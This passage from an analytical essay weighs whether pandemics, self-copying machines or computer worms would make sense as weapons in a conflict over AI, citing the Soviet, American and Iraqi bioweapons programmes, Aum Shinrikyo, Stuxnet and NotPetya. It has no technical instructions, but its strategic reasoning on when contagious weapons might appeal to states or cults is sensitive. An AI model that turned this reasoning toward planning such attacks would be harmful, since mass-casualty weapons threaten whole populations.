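### Whether these weapons suit a war over AI

An uncontrollable disease is a poor weapon for the Terrans because they are fighting to save humanity. Joy thought that nanotechnology could produce weapons that harmed only one region or one genetic group. But Cosmists differ from Terrans in their beliefs, and would live among them and be related to them, so no disease could harm only the Cosmists.

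A Terran who would accept any number of deaths short of extinction might consider a pandemic anyway. But nobody could know in advance that it would stop short of extinction, and the survivors would still have the chips and the published research.

A state that wanted to stop a rival's AI programme would have little use for a pandemic either. Disease kills people but leaves data centres standing. Covid-19 closed offices around the world in 2020, yet OpenAI released GPT-3 that year. People might mistake a deliberate outbreak for a natural one, which would hide the attacker's identity, but the disease would still soon infect the attacker's own population, including its engineers.

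Armies have mostly seen contagion as a drawback. The American programme concentrated on diseases that do not spread easily between people, and when Nixon ended it in 1969 he said that biological weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". In 1942, thousands of Japanese troops in China reportedly fell ill after entering an area that their own side had contaminated. In 1979, an accidental release from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, even though the disease does not normally spread from person to person.

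The Soviet programme is still the most serious counterexample, because a great power spent decades preparing a weapon that might have killed its own citizens. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's senior officials, moved to the United States in 1992 and said that it had prepared smallpox for use against American cities. Soviet planners apparently intended it for an all-out war, in which they would already have lost so much that the risk of infecting their own people mattered less. They may also have expected distance to protect them. A government today would have less reason to expect that, since Covid-19 reached nearly every country within about three months.

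Aum Shinrikyo is a different kind of exception. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that a final war was coming and that his followers would survive it. The prospect of a worldwide disaster may not deter a group like that. A violent offshoot of the movement against AI could conceivably come to think the same way, though it would then be abandoning the aim that led it to oppose AI.

Some governments might want biological weapons only as a threat. Iraq filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents before the Gulf War of 1991, and its officials later told UN inspectors that commanders were to use them if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad. But Iraq had kept the weapons secret, so its enemies could not know exactly what threat they faced. Any state that has joined the treaty has this problem, because it cannot announce such weapons without admitting that it has broken the law.

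Even so, AI could make such a threat more tempting. A state that expected a rival's superintelligence to find its submarines and missile launchers might look for another way to retaliate, and a biological weapon is much easier to hide than a submarine. This may be the most likely way for contagious weapons to enter a conflict over AI. The bluff would be dangerous, because the state would be threatening its own people too, and the rival might use its superintelligence to develop a vaccine quickly.

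In de Garis's story, the Cosmists on their asteroid could release a disease or a swarm of self-copying machines on Earth without exposing themselves. They are also the side willing to see humanity replaced. If his war happened in that form, a self-copying weapon would make more sense for them than for the Terrans. However, nobody has a space colony that could survive without supplies from Earth.

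Computer code is the self-copying weapon best suited to stopping an AI programme, because it can damage machines without infecting people. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, had spread to around 100,000 computers by 2010, but it was written to attack only one kind of industrial equipment and wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. Russian military hackers were less careful in 2017, when they released NotPetya against Ukraine. It spread to companies around the world, including some in Russia, and did about $10 billion of damage.
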